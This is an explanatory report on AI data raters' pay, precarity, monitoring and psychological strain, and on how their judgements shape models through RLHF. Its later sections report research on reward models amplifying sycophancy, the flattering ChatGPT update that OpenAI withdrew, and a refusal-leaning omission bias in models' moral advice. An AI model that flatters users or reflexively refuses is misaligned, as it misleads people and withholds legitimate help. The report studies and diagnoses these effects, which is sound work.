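Many raters can't get such help through their employer. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, only 23% of the 160 American data workers surveyed had health insurance from their employer. A contractor may also lose access to a company's counsellor when her project ends, although intrusive memories can continue long afterward.

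## How the work changes raters' beliefs and working lives

Even dull material can affect a rater. She may read hundreds of false statements in a week, like the claim that water boils at 108.3 °C in the mountains. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. They call this the illusory truth effect.

### Whether repeated claims seem truer

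In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested moderators at TaskUs, which moderates content for large technology firms. Four of the researchers worked for TaskUs and one for Google.

In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and of 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. This is a difference of 3.2 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 7.1%. Repetition raised belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. Whether a headline was true affected the ratings more than six times as much as repetition did.

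The researchers then had some people rate the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. In surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, this removed the effect of repetition on false headlines. It also worked in a second experiment with 239 moderators, although the true benefit there could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

The moderators were not moderating during these experiments. Deciding whether a post is false requires thinking about accuracy, so the job may give some protection that rating headlines for interest doesn't. The experiments also involved only one repetition within a single session. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect grew with more exposures, which is a reason to expect a stronger effect over months of work.

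More alarming claims rest on individual accounts. Former moderators told The Verge that the posts they reviewed had gradually made them doubt parts of the Holocaust, or doubt that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. Lin and colleagues mention these accounts as a reason for their study, but the shift they found on COVID headlines was three percentage points, far smaller than the changes the moderators described.

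How much this matters for a rater probably depends on what she is asked to judge. If she only judges which of two answers is friendlier, she is in much the same position as the people who rated headlines for interest. If she checks the facts first, she is closer to the group that the accuracy question protected. Judging accuracy first could therefore protect her own beliefs as well as her labels.

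A general warning that some answers contain errors would probably help less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations when researchers warned people before they saw the claims and 0.44 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cues about whether a particular claim was true or false did change the effect.

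### Repeated exposure to hate speech

Repetition may also dull a reader's reactions. In 2018 the psychologists Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski reported two surveys and an experiment in which people exposed to more hate speech were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced against the groups it attacked. The surveys can't show which came first, since prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but its participants weren't raters. Raters read slurs in order to judge them, and nobody knows whether reading that way protects against these effects.

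Desensitisation would also fit Beck's finding that raters labelled slightly fewer statements as hateful as a task went on, though the drift could have other causes. If raters do become less sensitive over months, their labels would be systematically biased.

### Keeping an AI's mistakes after its help ends

Raters may also pick up habits of judgement from the models they work with. The best experimental evidence is Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants looked at simulated tissue samples made of dark and light cells, and decided whether each one had a made-up disease. For half the participants, the rule was that a sample with more dark cells than light ones had the disease. Some participants saw a suggested diagnosis above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones,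 and right for all the others.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two further experiments, each with nearly 200 people from Prolific, tested what happened when the AI's help started or stopped partway through:

| Group | 40/60 samples misclassified in the first phase | In the second phase |
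|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, the AI's advice raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was on the screen and by 13 points after it was removed. In Experiment 3, errors barely fell even after people were told on the screen that the AI was off. People who had first practised alone and classified the samples well still made as many mistakes as anyone else once the AI began advising them.

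People who had relied on the AI may have been slow to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a false rule from it. Results for the five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the second explanation, because careful looking can't produce a right answer for them. In Experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who hadn't. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

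This happened even though about 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had detected errors in the AI's advice.

Among raters, these results apply best to those who check an AI's suggested labels. If an AI misreads emissions tables the same way every time, a rater who checks its work for a week might begin to misread them too.

Vicente and Matute's experiments are weaker evidence about raters who compare chatbot answers all day. These raters are asked to find fault with the AI's output, while the participants received it as advice. A chatbot's factual errors also vary from one answer to the next, which makes them harder to learn as a rule. And the participants lost the AI's help only moments before the second phase, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day. Ultimatum-game players stayed strict about unfair offers in a later session, which suggests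 that habits from training an AI can last, but they hadn't learned that habit from an AI.

Raters who read model text for months may get used to its recurring habits. After a thousand answers that open by praising the question, a rater might stop noticing the praise, or find an answer without it cold. She would then reward the habit in the next model, and later raters would see more of it. This is speculation, but a developer could test it by having raters judge the same answers before they start and again after three months, and having a comparison group do the same after spending those months rating text written by people.

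### Raters who come to distrust AI

Some raters say the work has made them trust AI less. BGR's *Many AI Experts Don't Trust AI Chatbots* recounts interviews from The Guardian, including one with a Google rater who now advises friends and family to avoid chatbots. Another worker, Brook Hansen, complained of vague instructions, minimal training and unrealistic time limits. A third said some colleagues who rated sensitive medical answers had only basic knowledge of the subject.

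These are individual accounts, and nobody seems to have measured raters' trust in AI before and after they took the job. Raters know things that users don't, such as how little time someone had to check a medical answer. But they may see an unusual selection of a model's answers. Some projects pay people to write "stumpers", prompts that the current model can't handle. Even if a model fails on only 5% of ordinary requests, a rater who submits only failures will spend her day looking at them, so she learns a lot about the kinds of mistakes it makes but very little about how common they are in ordinary use.

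Distrust isn't necessarily bad for the labels, since it went with catching more errors in the experiment with emissions tables.

### A union's survey of American data workers

The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 people in depth for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents included people who rate search results and people who work on chatbots.

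| Survey finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |
| Rely on public assistance, mainly for food or health care | 25% |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks to appear | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Regularly get tasks they haven't had adequate training for | 87% |

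More than half of the raters who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

TechEquity ran the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* with AWU-CWA, a union that has an interest in the results. The invitation said that the findings would inform policy ideas and support organisations "working to build worker power". Taking part was voluntary, and people with grievances had more reason to spend ten minutes on it. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but this sample wasn't random, so the true figures for all US data workers could differ from the survey's by more than that.

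The median respondent earned $15 an hour, close to the starting rates of $16 and $21 that Google's raters at GlobalLogic described in a Guardian report reproduced by Casilli. At that wage, the median week of 29 paid hours comes to $22,620 a year. If someone working those hours also waits eight unpaid hours a week, she earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour.

### Projects that stop without warning

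Reporters have described similar insecurity among better-paid professionals. Josh Dzieza, who wrote the English original of the feature about Katya for The Verge, spoke with dozens of workers, according to Longreads. They aren't a representative sample either, but several independently described the same pattern.

Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. On her next project, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out, so she began leaving dinner whenever her phone made a sound.

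The screenwriter Ruth Fowler had a similar experience. In an extract published by Longreads, she says four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. In her essay *I Work in Hollywood*, she counts 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months.

Dzieza traces much of this to the way developers buy data. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, orders a batch of work from chemists, then pauses the project while it tests whether the batch helped. If the developer changes its instructions and the tasks take longer, the supplier's original price no longer covers the work, so the supplier cuts pay or tells people to hurry. The developer may also decide it has enough chemistry and wants biology instead.

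Companies can also use a pause to lower pay. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos. It then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which the workers said was exactly the same job. Wilkins also reported in *Short Changed* that Mercor had scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates.

Mercor told Dzieza that this kind of contract work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. It told Fowler that it gives workers as much notice as it can. The contracts may well permit this, but Katya learned at 6:30 on a Sunday evening that her next job would start in 45 minutes, and workers can't plan much with so little notice.

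### Secrecy and monitoring

Many raters don't know who they are working for. Managers call the developer "the client" and give each project a code name. Workers who discover the client's identity can't tell even their colleagues. They can describe their experience to a future employer only in general terms, which makes it hard to use their good work to ask for better pay.

Secrecy also limits what a worker can consent to. One lawsuit against Mercor alleges that a man learned only after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to work if he left. In less extreme cases, secrecy can affect the labels, because a rater who doesn't know whether an answer is for schoolchildren or lawyers has to guess which tone would suit them.

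Mercor's contractors also install software called Insightful, which tracks their working time to the second. It can deduct time it classifies as unproductive, and if people stop typing for a few minutes, it prompts them to say whether they are working. Data companies say they need such software to count hours and to catch people who use AI to do the work.

Dzieza describes two workers who responded to the monitoring by turning the software off. Chris, a television producer, feared losing his place if he exceeded the target time, so he turned it off while he read instructions, and he sometimes finished tasks unpaid. A retail expert's target fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She turned the software off and asked chatbots to help her write a prompt that a chatbot couldn't answer.

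Unrecorded work can also mislead the company. If a worker spends five hours on a task but records three and a half, the target looks reasonable to her manager, and the next worker is given the same target even though nobody has met it. At $45 an hour, the worker who underreported her time earns $157.50 for the task, or $31.50 for each hour she worked.

### Training one's replacement

In the union's survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. These figures don't show how many jobs AI will replace.

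Some professionals joke grimly about training AI to replace them. According to Futurism, Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, tells her friends that she is training AI to take her job someday. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told another contractor, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave."

Many of these people, however, had lost work before they started training AI. Katya had lost her marketing work to AI, and Chris had lost a recurring job with a television company that now drafted episodes with ChatGPT. Lindsay, an illustrator, joined Mercor after 85% of her work had disappeared. Their own labels can't have caused those losses, but the labels can still make the model better at the work that remains in their professions, which helps explain why Lindsay described signing up as swallowing her hatred.

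One worker with a master's degree in linguistics had written rubrics steadily for a year, but only for questions that the model got wrong. Late in 2025 the model began finding the right papers on even the most obscure theories and Indigenous languages. He went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and then the project ended. Five months later he was still out of work. His account is good evidence that a model can improve until a particular rater is no longer useful, but it can't show how much his rubrics contributed to the improvement.

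Refusing the work might not protect anyone's profession, because a company can usually find another lawyer or screenwriter who needs the money. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Dzieza that workers might need organisations like unions to own their data collectively, so that companies couldn't play them off against one another. Such an organisation would give a refusal some force, but only if enough people with the relevant skill joined, including those in other countries.

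Other workers see training AI as the safer choice, and many are betting that it may be the only way to stay relevant, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes professional AI training as a clear example of new work that AI has created. Both views could hold for a while, since the number of trainers can grow even if each kind of expertise is in demand for only a year or two.

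### What raters like about the work

Katya had fun with the models on her first project. The pay was very good, and she said it was like having a real job. Dzieza also spoke to a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month and a chemist who had found assignments demonstrating poker and singing. Some of Google's raters at GlobalLogic were thankful to have work in a poor job market.

High hourly rates don't always produce a high income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45 an hour. Three hours a day may be ideal for someone with another job. Bianet describes full-time employees who take these projects outside office hours, and even the union's report has a section on how workers value flexible and accessible work. But flexibility is worth much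 less to someone who has to watch a screen all evening in case a task appears.

There is less evidence of pride among raters. One man with a master's in divinity taught voice models to respond with suitable feeling, for example to a user whose dog had died. Such work could easily seem worthwhile, but he lost access to it without explanation and decided to become a chaplain. Telling raters what their work improved might help, as it seemed to help moderators, but this is difficult when the client's identity is secret.

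This report describes no representative survey of how satisfied raters are. Reporters may hear more from raters with complaints, and confidentiality agreements may discourage both happy and unhappy raters from talking.

Katya's experience suggests that the conditions can matter more than the task. Her third project was nearly identical to the first, but besides writing the rubrics she had to find prompts that made the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. She eventually applied for a job at a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours from week to week.

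## How raters' judgements become a model's values

A rater's labels can affect a model long after she has left the project. The size of the effect depends on what training does to small differences between labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) traces one such difference from the label to the finished model.

### A three-point shift

Suppose a user writes that their partner has just left. Answer A spends several sentences on how painful this must be. Answer B acknowledges the pain briefly and suggests calling a friend. Raters normally split evenly between the two. But some have spent weeks reading distressing conversations, and in that state they choose A 65% of the time, a shift of 15 percentage points. If they produce 20% of the labels, the overall share for A is:

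0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%

The reward model turns this share into scores. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap moves from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

The last step is to train the main model on those scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, because a model that only chases a high score may drift into odd text that the reward model happens to like. In an idealised version of this training, the result is:

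odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(score gap / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A model that was equally likely to write either answer would now write A about 77% of the time when it writes one of the two.

| Penalty strength (λ) | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
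| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when the penalty weight λ is 1. A weaker penalty makes it exaggerate the split, because training pushes the model towards higher scores and A scores higher, even if only slightly.

Training also amplifies good judgements, which limits the damage. Suppose raters in their normal state prefer B by 60 to 40, and the same three-point shift reduces that preference to 57 to 43. With λ at 0.1, A's share of the trained model's answers rises from about 2% to about 6%. A small bias therefore matters most when raters would otherwise have little preference between the answers.

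Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and the 15 points to illustrate the arithmetic, and the penalty strengths in the table are also assumptions. Real training only approximates the formula, and a reward model fitted to thousands of pairs at once may not reproduce the gap for any particular pair.

In Horter and colleagues' tests with simulated labels, the model exaggerated the labels' bias even more. Before training, it answered 42.4% of the trick questions correctly. After training on labels that favoured the correct and the tempting answer equally, it answered 47.9% correctly. When three labels in four favoured the tempting answer, it was correct less than 2% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels were right. Giving less weight to suspect labels raised accuracy to 67.6%, but barely reduced the kinds of error that the researchers' AI judge couldn't recognise.

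### Why more raters don't remove the shift

Like any systematic bias, the shift would survive the hiring of more raters, unless the new ones worked under better conditions.

Raters who share their conditions also provide less information than their number suggests. If 200 people at one site have the same manager and the same run of upsetting prompts, their labels will tend to move together. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a standard formula:

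effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. A correlation of 0.1 means that about a tenth of the variation in labels comes from differences between groups. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with each rater giving one label, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so they count as about 48 independent raters.

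A result from 1,000 independent raters has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With 48 independent raters, the margin is about 14 points, so a developer would be unlikely to detect a three-point shift. Adding people to the same five groups hardly helps. With 10,000 raters in groups of 2,000, the effective number is still about 50. If the original 1,000 people were in 50 groups of 20, the effective number would be about 345.

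Correlation and bias are separate problems, though. If one site leans towards A and another towards B, the average becomes less certain without moving in a particular direction. A strain that affects raters at every site shifts the average even if they never meet. In the example, the shift stays at three points whatever the correlation is.

Nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose a value of 0.1 because other surveys of people in groups have found substantial correlations.

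### Whether distress changes what raters prefer

The example assumes that strain makes raters favour comforting answers, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose as a hypothesis. They expect raters under sustained strain to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. Their reasons come from general psychology. People use their mood as a guide when they evaluate things, and distress makes them look for closeness and safety.

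Nobody has tested this on raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge they don't know whether content moderators' strain carries over when the same people compare answers. The direction of the effect isn't obvious. A drained rater might find a long comforting answer tiresome and choose a shorter one, or become numb and stop noticing tone.

The most direct prediction is that the more distressing content a rater reads, the more she will prefer answers that validate the user. Testing this would require companies' records of who rated what and when. Even with those records, a shift in her choices could come from changes in the prompts over the same period rather than in her psychological state.

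Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a test that outsiders could run. It would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training, on 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, borderline safety questions and neutral topics. The test would measure, for example, how early each answer validates the user's feelings. A rise in validation after preference training would be interesting, but it couldn't reveal any rater's mood, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, provided the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in that stage. Developers may also train a model to be warm on purpose.

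A randomised experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give some raters an hour of upsetting conversations and others an hour of dull ones, then have both groups compare the same answers. This would raise an ethical problem, because the experiment would have to distress people deliberately.

### How training amplifies flattery

There is better evidence about raters' preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on that preference makes a model more sycophantic.

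They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Each answer has the weight exp(score/λ) from the formula above. They prove that idealised training makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers have the higher average weight. If training is light, this depends on which group has the higher average score.

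Heavy training can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.3, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 1. Corrections have the higher average score, 0.3 against 0.1. With λ at 1, they also have the higher average weight, 1.35 against 1.17. With heavier training, at a λ of 0.1, the charming answer's weight is so large that the agreeing answers' average weight is more than a hundred times that of the corrections. Flattery would then rise, although a developer who checked only the average scores would expect it to fall.

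The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with a particular falsehood before training. If it almost never did, training has little to amplify. Multiplying the odds by 3.3 raises a 50% rate of agreement to 77%, but a 0.1% rate to only about 0.3%.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the reward model may not learn to favour it, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons, but only 5% of the time in a tenth where it is absurd. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the nine small wins add up to about 1.8 and the one large loss is about 2.9, so on balance the reward model would favour correction.

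Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that went along with the mistake had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged a previous answer by asking if the model was sure.

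On most prompts, the reward models favoured the truth. The researchers generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from a larger number of answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model leaned towards agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

This is good evidence for the second half of the chain, from scores to behaviour, although picking answers by score would be expected to favour the kind that scored well. The first half, from raters to scores, rests on the theory and on other researchers' data. Shapira and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare these answers, so they couldn't measure how much of the lean came from raters. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of real preference labels helps fill that gap. With λ at 0.1, even a lead of six points,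 about the most they found for any one feature, would multiply an answer's odds by about 11. But raters also like truthfulness, which counts against agreeing with a user who is wrong.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT strikingly flattering, the best-known case of training that rewarded the wrong thing. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the company had given too much weight to short-term preference signals, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users. The case therefore supports the general mechanism, in which people's liking for agreement enters the reward and training amplifies it. It is weak evidence that paid raters reward flattery, because they were judging other people's conversations.

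Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models, because someone who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They didn't test this, but it fits the finding that Chatbot Arena voters, who write their own prompts, favoured agreement with mistaken moral and personal views far more than Anthropic's raters did.

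### Reward models that exaggerate

A reward model can favour a feature, such as length, more strongly than the people whose labels it learned from. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' single-feature tests, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The models chose the longer version about 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as people did.

Across five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences. That understates the difference, because the model tended to favour features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

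Jargon is the clearest case. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This small preference may have been for accuracy rather than jargon, since experts' answers may be both more technical and more accurate. The labels alone can't distinguish these reasons. If jargon is easier to detect than accuracy, a reward model may learn to reward jargon. It will then do so even in an answer with no other merit, although people mostly preferred the plain version.

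The reward models exaggerated only some of people's preferences, however. They matched people's liking for lists and chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The people in the test had not labelled the training data, so some of the disagreement may be between two groups of raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the models by training them on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. On flattery, however, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already preferred flattery less often than people did and the correction widened the gap.

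### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy, which is how often it picks the same answer as a rater in comparisons it hasn't seen. To examine how well this test catches bad labels, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public data and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. He then trained two reward models on the comparisons, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 2 billion.

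Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. For the smaller model, the gap fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For the larger one, this took 32.6%. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most developers, yet the smaller reward model now picked a different answer in about 11% of the test comparisons.

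A single pair of answers helps to explain why. If raters prefer A by 70 to 30 and someone flips 24% of the labels at random, A still leads by about 60 to 40. But the gap on the Bradley–Terry scale halves, from 0.85 to 0.42. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it does not change.

Spoiling the labels also changed how the reward models ranked answers. This is more worrying than the smaller gaps, because if every gap halved, a developer could get the same trained model by halving the penalty. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the spoiled reward models to pick the best. He judged their picks with the reward model trained on untouched labels. The more labels he had spoiled, the less the picks improved on a random choice. The reward model with half its labels flipped had come to rank answers partly by length. Its picks were no better than random,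 but the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, he nearly destroyed the signal, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If raters make more mistakes on close calls, as seems likely, an estimate based on random mistakes understates the damage.

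The experiment has two limits as evidence about raters. Wu's standard for a good answer was a reward model trained on the original labels, which contain many mistakes. He also flipped labels at random, so he was studying random error, not systematic bias. The usual test is even less useful for detecting bias, because developers normally take test labels from the same raters who produced the training data, whereas Wu kept his test labels clean. If those raters all favour flattery, a reward model that has learned the same preference will match their labels and pass.

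### Caution in moral advice

Bias can also appear in the advice a model gives. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

When a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In other moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they were more inclined to recommend doing nothing. A second study, with 490 people, found the same thing and also a tendency to answer "no". *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) also describes this tendency. A model that has it might advise against reporting a colleague, but also advise against staying silent if the user reversed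 the question.

Cheung and colleagues trace these biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. Horter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can pick up biases at that stage. But this fine-tuning uses example answers and developers' safety rules as well as raters' comparisons, so the finding doesn't show that raters in particular caused the biases.

The tendency to answer "no" is especially hard to explain as a copy of human judgement, because Cheung and colleagues didn't find it in people. It could be a side effect of rewarding caution. If raters and guidelines favour refusals over risky answers in thousands of unrelated conversations, a model may learn that "no" is generally the safer reply. Separating the stages of fine-tuning would test this guess.

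### Values from earlier training

Raters' comparisons come late in a model's training, and some researchers think the model's values are largely in place by then. In the training formula, this would mean the odds before preference training matter more than the scores. Those odds come from pre-training and from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models through supervised fine-tuning and then studied what preference training added. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

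A small Llama model's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within about the first tenth of supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, instead raised its average probability of a supportive stance by 15 points. The models largely adopted the stance of their examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

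Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets then caused "minimal to no" drift, which understates the changes in their own figures. On one dataset, the standard method with a separate reward model raised support for action on climate change by 20 points. Another method raised support for immigration by 18 points, more than Alpaca had. Many of the other changes were smaller, as they say.

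The researchers attribute the small changes to the content of the comparisons. The two answers in a pair usually took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style, so the labels carried little information about immigration. To test this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the labels favoured support, direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by 53 points, while the standard method did not change it. When the labels favoured opposition, the standard method moved support by only two points. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes, consistent with the formula.

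This is a serious objection to any claim that a difference of three percentage points in the labels must cause a large change in the model. With a strong enough penalty, even labels that all favour the same kind of response may change the model very little. Applying the worked example to a real model requires knowing how strong that model's penalty is, which developers seldom publish.

The study is less reassuring about flattery and padding. If the answers in a typical pair differ mainly in length and tone, a model can learn mainly about length and tone from the labels. Raters' comparisons probably influence how agreeable or wordy a model is more than whether it supports immigration.

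The result also doesn't cleanly separate the influence of raters from that of supervised fine-tuning, because raters write many of the example answers, as Katya did on her first project. The WildChat answers came from a model that OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the models trained on those answers were neutral because the original model tended to give neutral answers. Raters' judgements may therefore pass from one model to the next through example answers, without being identified as raters' judgements.

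Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports a similar finding for a much larger system. The researchers compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. They tested how often each version refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, cheated on a programming task and chose wrongly in dilemmas. To their surprise, the finished versions behaved very similarly to the earlier ones. The researchers caution against extending the result to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

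If supervised fine-tuning matters that much, a developer might try to remove a bad trait by deleting the examples that display it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up from the same team, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. A trait can evidently survive after the obvious examples of it are removed, which makes it harder to trace to the people who wrote the training examples.

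### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has leanings before it is trained on any of the raters' labels. The reward model's scores therefore reflect those leanings as well as the raters' judgements.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work with this method had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

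The new study found the pattern more widely. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships relatively higher, while the Llama-based models did so for words about individual achievement. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The language models themselves showed the same split, including versions that had only been pre-trained.

To see whether labels could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed with more data. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than twice the 40,000 in HelpSteer3-Preference. But a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 still showed a striking gap. Those researchers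 had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

The experiment tested only one-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" doesn't necessarily affect a conversation about a divorce or a tax return. But the experiment held the raters' contribution constant and still produced different values, which is strong evidence that labels aren't the only source of a model's values. This also complicates Shapira and colleagues' result, because a reward model's preference for answers that agree with the user may come partly from its pre-training text, in which people often agree with one another.

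### Principles that developers write

A model can also learn values from written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, through AI feedback without raters. Shapira and colleagues say their findings support such methods, because a rule against flattery doesn't depend on whether people enjoy being flattered.

In practice, written principles and raters' judgements are hard to separate. OpenAI's Project Lily guides warn raters against flattery, but the rule reaches the model through the people who apply it. A rater who follows it carefully passes on the company's values, but if she misses subtle flattery because she likes it, she passes on her own taste for it.

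An AI judge has the same difficulty if it has the bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in such judges. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a judge can pass this bias to the model it trains, which may later become a judge itself. A bias that began with tired or flattered people could then spread through several generations of models with no human rater involved.

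## Testing the ratings and organising the work

A developer should check preference labels for faults before training a reward model on them, because the usual accuracy test may not reveal those faults afterwards. Most of the useful checks, such as repeated comparisons, have to be part of the labelling task from the start.

Outsiders can rarely test the ratings. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who analyse RLHF as a form of survey design, read OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is too limited to evaluate the finished systems meaningfully. The testing therefore falls to whoever collects or buys the labels.

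### Five checks and what they miss

The simplest check is to show a rater the same comparison again. In *Position*, the version of their study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats expose raters who click at random, but not those who always pick the longer answer.

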